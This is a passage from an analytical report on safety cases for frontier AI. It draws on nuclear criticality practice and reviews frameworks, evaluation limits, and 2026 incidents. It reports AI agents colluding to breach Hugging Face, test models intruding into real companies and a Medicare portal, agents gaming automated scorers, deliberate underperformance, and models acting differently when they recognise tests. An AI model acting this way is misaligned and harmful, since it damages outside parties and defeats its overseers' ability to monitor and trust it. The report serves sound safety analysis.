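Anthropic has also published evidence that its procedures can fail, including an August 2026 account of reviewers who dismissed real warnings about flawed training environments. That fault was found after the event, whereas a safety case would have to assume beforehand that reviewers might dismiss a real warning and then work out what could follow.

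The table sets out the failure that each document starts from and what its authors need people to do correctly.

| Document | Assumed failure | What people must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (2024) | A deployed model causes a catastrophe | Testing before release |
| Buhl and colleagues (2024) | Any unacceptable risk from the model | Deciding which risks are unacceptable |
| Cyber inability template (2024) | A model carries out a new kind of cyberattack | Testing what the model can do |
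| OpenAI, preparedness (2025) | A model at a High or Critical threshold causes severe harm | Spotting the threshold and judging the safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy (2025, since replaced) | A model pursues misaligned goals | Identifying the risks and escalating serious ones |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | A model reaches an alert threshold | Reviewing and approving the response |
| OpenAI, training (September 2026) | A model misbehaves during reinforcement learning | Most checks and approvals, though an unanswered alert triggers a pause |
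| OpenAI, layered protection (November 2026) | One layer of protection fails | The safety review before each new stage |

No published account of these documents describes a case that assumes a procedure is breached to a stated extent. The unanswered alert comes closest, because OpenAI names the lapse and provides a response to it.

An entry as specific as DOE's "double batching" might read, "The person on call dismisses a genuine alert, and the run continues for eight hours until the next shift." Unlike the entry "reviewer error", this would let an analyst ask why nobody would leave the run going for longer, and work out what the agent could do in those eight hours.

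### What the law requires developers to assess

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) released the framework in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

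OpenAI defines the risks it must assess as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from its most advanced models. These include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The wording follows California's law, which also counts serious injuries. New York's legislature originally set a higher casualty threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured in its RAISE Act, but the state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

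The company sorts the risks into four groups: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It also covers a model that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

These figures determine which harms are serious enough to assess, but they do not give a worst credible failure, because a $1 billion loss and a $100 billion loss both exceed the threshold. The single-incident condition can also exclude large total losses. If a model contributed to 1,000 unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no one incident would come near the threshold. OpenAI's definition could still cover such harm, since the two figures are only examples.

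OpenAI's "foreseeable" is close to the "reasonably foreseeable" test in ONR's criticality guide. Nuclear analysts, however, apply that test to each upset and can draw on decades of experience with plants and materials. OpenAI applies its test to the final harm, so a developer could foresee a cyberattack in general without listing the mistakes by its own staff that might lead to one.

The framework does include safety margins, which the European code also asks for. OpenAI gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold if the company cannot rule it out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a minimum, since users may later get more capability from the model. Both practices allow for uncertainty about the model, but not for staff who fail to apply the safeguards that the threshold triggers. Thomas's "subcritical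 limit" had the same gap, because it covered errors in the calculation but not a worker who loaded two batches.

OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. One such condition could be a breached procedure, such as nobody reviewing the monitoring alerts for 24 hours. Under the framework, OpenAI chooses the conditions, with recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts.

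One part of the framework does consider procedures that fail even when people follow them. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection and might hide software flaws that "survive expert review". Even a careful expert's sign-off would then give little protection. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so a developer could not yet use them to calculate how often reviewers would miss a flaw.

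Future standards may go further. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. They have not settled who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.

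### What safety engineers criticise

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without many of the methods behind it. Established hazard analysis starts from a list of everything that could cause harm. Analysts remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. The AI literature tends to start from dangerous capabilities and catastrophic outcomes instead.

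This can leave a hazard without a clear place in the safety case. For example, a well-known hazard is that a developer accidentally gives a model the wrong goal. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this counts only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. In a conventional analysis, the team would list the wrong goal first and then work out the range of harm it could cause, including small losses that might warn of larger ones.

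They also object to relying on tests at the end of development. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and a successful test is only part of the evidence. A developer that points to a model's good behaviour in tests leaves out most of this history. In the cyber inability template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

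Their most relevant criticism for procedural controls is of a later paper by Hilton and colleagues, which Feakins and colleagues read as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for "low-capability systems". They suggest the reverse may be true, since the more capable and less transparent a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. The accident at Tokai-mura supports their suggestion, because JCO's own safety group had approved changes to the process.

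David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who led the company's work on safety transparency, makes the related complaint that AI laboratories have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he described OpenAI's approach to safety as reactive. This is one person's view of a company he had just left, but OpenAI did introduce many of its present rules after incidents.

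The newer approach is partly defensible. Clymer and colleagues said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed safety work across a system's life. AI developers also have less to build on than older industries do. A criticality analyst can calculate how much uranium a vessel can safely hold, but an AI developer may not know what a new model can do until it has trained it, because of the emergent behaviour OpenAI described. Feakins and colleagues accept that some mathematical methods will be hard to apply to such systems, but still think developers can use hazard lists, named risk owners and records of accepted risk, none of which requires a precise model of the AI.

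Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks writing safety cases harms developers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is convincing only if the developer starts the case early enough to change its plans. Otherwise, the staff who write the case have an incentive to defend a model the company has already paid to train.

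OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the criticism. The company wants the documentation before a run starts or continues, and a new security hole can reopen the case. But the guidelines cover only one stage of training, and Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases by stage because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another. The November account covers more stages and puts a review between them, but a series of reviews doesn't amount to one argument about the whole system.

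Feakins and colleagues do not cover failures of human procedures either. The two hazardous events in their worked example both concern the model. In one, the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in the other, it only appears to share its developers' aims. To cover procedures, the hazard analysis they recommend would also have to include mistakes such as a reviewer dismissing a genuine alert or an engineer leaving a network connection open, and assess how much harm each could cause.

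## Why is AI behaviour hard to bound?

An analyst who uses an entry such as "the person on call dismisses a genuine alert, and the run continues for eight hours" must say how much harm the agent could do in that time. Analysts can calculate the equivalent harm for a fuel plant, but doing so for an AI system is difficult for several reasons.

### No single quantity limits the harm

A criticality analyst can convert almost any mistake into a few physical quantities, such as the mass of uranium and the amount of water. The calculation for three batches is the same whether the worker was tired, misread a label or wanted to finish early. An AI agent's mistakes have no common measure of this kind. The purchasing account's balance limits only one type of harm, as the example of the suppliers' passwords showed.

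Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI with older critical systems such as flight controls and nuclear reactors. Engineers in those fields choose a worst credible event of each type, such as the largest tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit a reactor building. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to list enough types of event for AI. Hazards depend on the setting, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where its customers will use it. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own, because the same program could be harmless in one aircraft and dangerous in another.

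They also warn that small risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. If a model overpays by £1 per order, one company may never notice, but customers who together place 100 million orders a year will lose £100 million.

The purchasing company knows which accounts and data its agent can use, so it can list the harms possible in that setting instead of everything AI might do. This works well if the agent can only fill in an order form. If the agent can also run any command on the company's computers, the list has to cover everything a computer can do. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot do this, because it no longer controls the setting.

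### Failures can follow a goal

Under the NRC's "no reason or motive" ground, an accident can be ruled out if it would take a long, strange series of errors, because a worker has nothing to gain from making them. But an AI agent trained to earn a high score may have a reason to take every step of an equally strange series if it ends with a completed task.

An agent pursuing a goal is also more likely than a random accident to get through a gap in a safeguard. Suppose a sandbox has 50 places where an engineer might have left a gap, and each has a 1% chance of being open. An accident that strikes one place at random has a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries all 50 has about a 40% chance. A goal also weakens double contingency, because an agent that has got past one barrier may go on to the next. The two changes are then not independent, since the same goal causes both.

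After one of its 2026 incidents, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, the problem is not simply that the model is missing the rule, and better instructions may not be enough to prevent such actions.

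Astra's score is the best evidence that training can remove the problem, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The result supports the claim that the behaviour is now rarer, but not the "no reason or motive" argument, because Astra still works towards goals. Under the NRC's rule about accidents that have already happened, Sol's 48% would be enough to treat the failure as credible for similar agents.

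### Copies of one model share flaws

Suppose the purchasing company runs 100 agents, each with its own £200,000 account and a 1 in 1,000 chance of emptying it on any given day. The average loss is £20,000 a day whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, two or more agents will fail on the same day about once in 200 days, and the chance of all 100 failing together is negligible. But if the agents are copies of one model, and an unusual invoice format makes every copy misread the price, the company could lose £20 million on one day in every 1,000, or about once in three years.

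Engineers sometimes protect a system by adding a second component, developed separately by another team, and comparing the results. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this improves reliability, but it is very difficult to say by how much, and "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent". Copies of one AI model are not even developed separately. If one AI agent reviews another's requests and both run on the same model, a misleading invoice that fools the first agent may also fool the reviewer, much as a confusing screen can mislead two human approvers.

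The nuclear industry has THERP's figures for dependence between people, though the evidence for them is weak. Analysts of AI have less to use. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) proposes treating AI as a dependent failure mode but gives little evidence for how strong the dependence is. Without a measurement, a cautious analyst would assume that whatever defeats one copy of an AI system can defeat every copy.

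That assumption is probably too harsh for everyday errors, because copies receive different inputs and their answers vary even when the inputs are the same. One update can also repair a flaw that many copies share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company hosting a closed model, which users can reach only through its servers, can send a fix to all users. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot withdraw downloaded copies or guarantee that users will update them. However, a faulty central update also reaches everybody. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash, in which a defective update to security software disabled computers around the world.

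### Tests can miss what a model is able to do

A low test score may reflect a model's refusals rather than its ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports results on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts and scored 9.4%, so it must have succeeded on every attempt it didn't refuse. An older model, GPT-5.5, scored 94.1%.

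A safety case that used Fable's 0% score as a measure of its ability would be badly wrong if a user found a way round the refusals. An evaluator could instead count each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper limit on its ability. Because Fable refused every task, that limit would be 100%, so the test would not show how capable it is.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model's ability by not trying hard enough to elicit it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in 2026 and said it had probably slightly underestimated their maximum capability, because it had not tuned its set-up to get the most out of them. A determined attacker would have a reason to do that tuning.

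### OpenAI's attempt to measure the worst case

The most direct way to address this problem is to do what an attacker would do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning.

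The researchers first assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. For biology, they added expert datasets and trained the model to use a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the hardest, professional-level ones for the final test.

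They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold.

| Test | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the other three |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal to o3 on average |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Perhaps slightly better than before the training, but below o3 |
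| Simulated attacks on whole networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Neither change helped much with cyberattacks. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

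Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they might have fallen short of the true maximum. Their training data was limited and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, and an attacker might add back biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They were partly reassured on the last point because a similar OpenAI model, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, did about as well.

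METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR was satisfied on five of its six most urgent points, but OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. An outside reader can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

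The study resembles DOE's "double batching" entry more than most AI evaluations do, because it tests whether the system can tolerate a breach of a stated size. Its weak point is the justification for considering no larger breach. METR was not asked to consider an actor with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new version, and the study gives no reason to treat that scenario as not credible.

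Wallace and colleagues' comparisons are also out of date. They wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High for cyberattacks, but 13 months later OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the level above High. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

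### Models that recognise tests

A safety case needs to cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Tests are a poor guide to the model's tendencies if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators call this detection evaluation awareness. They look for it in the model's written reasoning and, with more difficulty, in its internal activity.

The figures for 2026 are high enough to matter, though they measure different things. The trade news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic reported that its model Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary, reports that Anthropic's researchers also examined the internal activity of another model, Mythos Preview, and found signs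 in about 29% of transcripts that it considered it might be in a test.

That summary also breaks the results down by turn, meaning each step in a conversation. Evaluators found clear awareness in 7.6% of turns. In 6.5% of all turns, the awareness appeared only in the internal activity, so someone who read only the model's output would have noticed about one case in seven.

How much test recognition distorts a result depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises a random 41.1% of tests. The true rate of misbehaviour would then be 1.7 times the measured rate, which a safety margin could easily cover. But if it recognises 99% of the scenarios where it would otherwise be most likely to misbehave, the true rate in those scenarios would be 100 times the measured rate.

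Anthropic tried to measure the effect of evaluation awareness by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of it. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while most other results barely changed (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). This suggests that evaluation awareness distorted that model's results only to a limited extent. An innocent explanation is that asking "Is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

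Deliberate underperformance would be harder to account for. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to score badly on purpose, it could do so without being detected. However, Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall in the company's tests.

### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An analyst who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is how 100 correctly rejected fake orders give a limit of 3%.

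| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 56 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

The third row has roughly as many trials as a simulation that OpenAI ran on Astra, which used more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra did receive flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, about half as many as Sol. One failure in 10,000 trials would raise the limit from 300 per million to about 470.

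Critical systems often need far lower failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. AI developers can run a million copies at once and finish in 125 days, but cost then becomes the obstacle. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated cyberattack by Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost $850,000 and 3 million would cost $255 million.

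The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator who runs 100 scenarios 100 times each has run 10,000 trials. But if failure depends mainly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3%.

As with staff error rates, none of this limits how bad a failure could be. Suppose the purchasing company runs 10,000 test orders without overspending. Over a million real orders, the agent might still overspend 300 times. The total loss would be £3,000 if each error cost £10, but £60 million if each one emptied a £200,000 account that the company then refilled. The company can't tell from the test orders which loss to expect, because none of them overspent. If the test account held only £500, a £200,000 loss could not have occurred in testing.

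Analysts can also use test results to forecast failures too rare to appear in the tests. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so an analyst can work out how likely a particular harmful answer was even when the model gave a safe one. If the highest of these probabilities rises steadily as the analyst tries more questions, the analyst can extend the trend to estimate when the harmful answer would first appear in normal use. Wallace and colleagues made a simpler forecast of rare successes by fitting a curve to gpt-oss's results. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but would deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

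Both methods extrapolate a trend in a behaviour that the analyst must name first. They can improve estimates of how often a known failure will happen, but they do not find failures that nobody has listed.

### A bound can expire

The mass a vessel can safely hold stays the same from year to year unless someone alters the vessel or its surroundings. But an AI system's limits can change when the developer updates the model, staff give it a new tool, or customers find a new use for it. The browser in OpenAI's biology tests shows how much a tool can matter.

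New uses can appear quickly. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", agents that use the same model and run continuously. Evidence from hour-long tasks may not apply to them. OpenAI also corrected some health results in the card because it had misconfigured the evaluation, so a safety case that cited the original results would have needed a correction too.

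Less visible changes can also matter. *Beyond Success Rate* reran the GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Verification can affect what a user is allowed to do, but the test logs do not record the account's status, so a reviewer with only the logs could not tell which results came before verification and which came after.

A comparison with other models can become outdated even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on the model's small advantage over existing open models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could raise dangerous capabilities without any single large step. If each of ten releases scores three points above the best model before it, the last scores 30 points above the original best model.

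The purchasing company could freeze the model and the agent's tools, and review any change beforehand, as nuclear operators do. AISI points out that open-weight models make this easier, because the provider cannot alter or withdraw them. But the company would then give up the central repairs that make shared flaws less dangerous. Freezing the model also wouldn't stop suppliers from learning what kind of invoice misleads it.

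### Are today's limits on skill enough?

A sceptic could accept all these problems and still think they matter little in practice, because current systems lack the skill to do great harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes that model's independent ability to carry out cyberattacks as "competent but clearly bounded". AISI's tests give this view some support. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

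A measured limit on a model's skill applies only to that model on the date it was tested. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working attacks on browser software, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. Both were well behind the closed models. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safety case for Beam might reasonably use Beam's results, but those results could not bound the skill of next year's model.

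Limits on an agent's access are a better reason for confidence, because the operator sets them. If the purchasing agent can access only one account, its skill at cyberattacks matters much less. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest for narrow agents with few permissions and weakest for coding agents inside AI companies, which need broad access to be useful.

### Is the necessary theory missing?

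Bloomfield and Rushby think more testing alone would not solve the problem. Engineers of conventional software have theories that connect measurements to useful claims. For example, if their tests have exercised a program's code in a specified way, an established theory lets them conclude that it contains no unreachable code. AI developers can measure how often a model fails when testers attack it, but they have no comparable theory for inferring how it will behave in use. Since nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, they must rely on methods that treat it as a black box, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence".

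Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how demanding it would be to reach high confidence in a safety case. They examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks, which depended on seven components all being true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 70%. They doubt that developers could reach 99.3% for claims about uncertain future events. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that no other argument supports the conclusion, so adding different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it.

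The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Bloomfield and Rushby. OpenAI acknowledges the gap they describe in its caveat about unobserved failures, and test recognition widens that gap. Yet their account of aviation suggests that a theory of model behaviour would not be enough. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its specification. The accidents came from earlier mistakes, when engineers overlooked a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A developer who could prove that a model always met its specification would still need to know which harms the specification should rule out.

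The lack of a theory affects only claims about how the model behaves. The purchasing company can show that the bank refuses payments above the balance, even though it cannot show what its agent will try to buy, because the evidence about the bank does not depend on how the model works.

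## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about assumed limits?

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded limits that both companies had expected to hold. The published reports describe what staff expected but do not name a worst credible failure, so the agents' behavior can only be compared with those expectations.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox isolated from the other agents and without direct internet access. Both limits were engineered controls. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

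Neither assumed limit held. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. An analyst who had chosen one escaped agent as the worst credible failure would have underestimated the number of agents involved by a factor of about 700.

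OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
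| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to ExploitGym | They stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert came two weeks before the attack. After the July repairs, agents reached the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

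Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to check whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An alert finally led OpenAI to its own agents, but it concerned separate activity inside the company's research systems, which had played no part in the attack.

### Anthropic's open test networks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that the company's models had entered three organisations' systems during tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts gave each model a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access. The connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

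The lack of internet access was meant to be an engineered limit, but it depended on people configuring the network correctly. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on this one layer of defence.

In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

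These incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a sample of 10,000 would have had a 65% chance of containing none of the six. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests finished, so it could easily have missed the incidents.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and had found all three by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July but could at first reach only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not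 said who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

The first count of incidents was too low. In August, staff found transcripts that the original search had missed, including some from a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's later alignment assessment reports a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk, details missing from the July account.

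### The Medicare portal

In the Australian incident, the agent was allowed to use the internet. OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent was expected to use only information that websites made available to it. This limit resembled a procedural control, but with an agent rather than a person having to comply. The engineered barrier belonged to the Australian government, which ran a website of statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

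The agent entered the portal without authorisation, read some of its internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The portal held combined figures on health spending and drug subsidies, not individual records. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quoted Australia's deputy prime minister as saying the information was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence".

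KBIA dated the breach to 18 July, but documents later presented to parliament put it on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses those documents to reconstruct the response. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI said it spent this second delay validating and investigating the facts.

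The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach after nine days. The government had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

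### The September training run

In September, an incident during training led OpenAI to pause. The training run had continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert, which was about five times as long as allowed if the 30-minute deadline in OpenAI's August rules applied.

In this incident, a person received the warning in time to act on it. The assumed limit was a human procedure, and it failed between the acknowledgement of the warning and the decision to stop.

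### Human failure and model behaviour

People were clearly responsible for some failures, such as the configuration error that left a network connection open and OpenAI's 29-day wait before emailing Australia. But in the two larger incidents, human mistakes and model behaviour affected each other.

ExploitGym contained tasks that were probably impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The flawed test gave agents a reason to look for another way to get a high score, but it did not force them to attack anyone. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

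OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing parts of their environment they were not supposed to use, and this became more common during one of the relevant training runs. One could attribute the behaviour to a tendency of the model or to a mistake by the people who designed the training. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, so it provides no independent evidence for dividing the cause between the two.

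The two reports also emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. If a company responded only by removing published answers, its agents might still try to deceive the scorer.

Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. After investigating further, it decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that favours continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

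To test this, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by chance in the original run, since it continued in most of the repeated attempts.

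The AI Security Institute reported an incident in which its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur without misconfiguration. Misconfiguration was probably important in Anthropic's own incidents, however, because the models could not have reached the victims through a closed network. Anthropic found no single root cause in training and could not say how much each factor contributed.

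METR has said that a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that this could take weeks or months. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and its later agreement with Anthropic allows eight weeks, with an option to extend.

### Would one assumed breach have covered these events?

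Suppose each company had written a safety case that allowed for one specific human lapse. The table compares that assumption with what happened.

| Incident | Human lapse in the safety case | Would it have covered the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | On-call staff let a suspicious run continue | No, because the sandbox and the separation between agents also failed |
| Anthropic's tests | Someone leaves the network open | Yes, if the case also assumed that the model would attack real systems |
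| Medicare portal | Nobody notices a breach for eight weeks | Only if the case also assumed that the agent would enter without permission |
| September training run | A reviewer acknowledges an alert but does not stop the run | Yes for the delay, if the case allowed at least two and a half hours |

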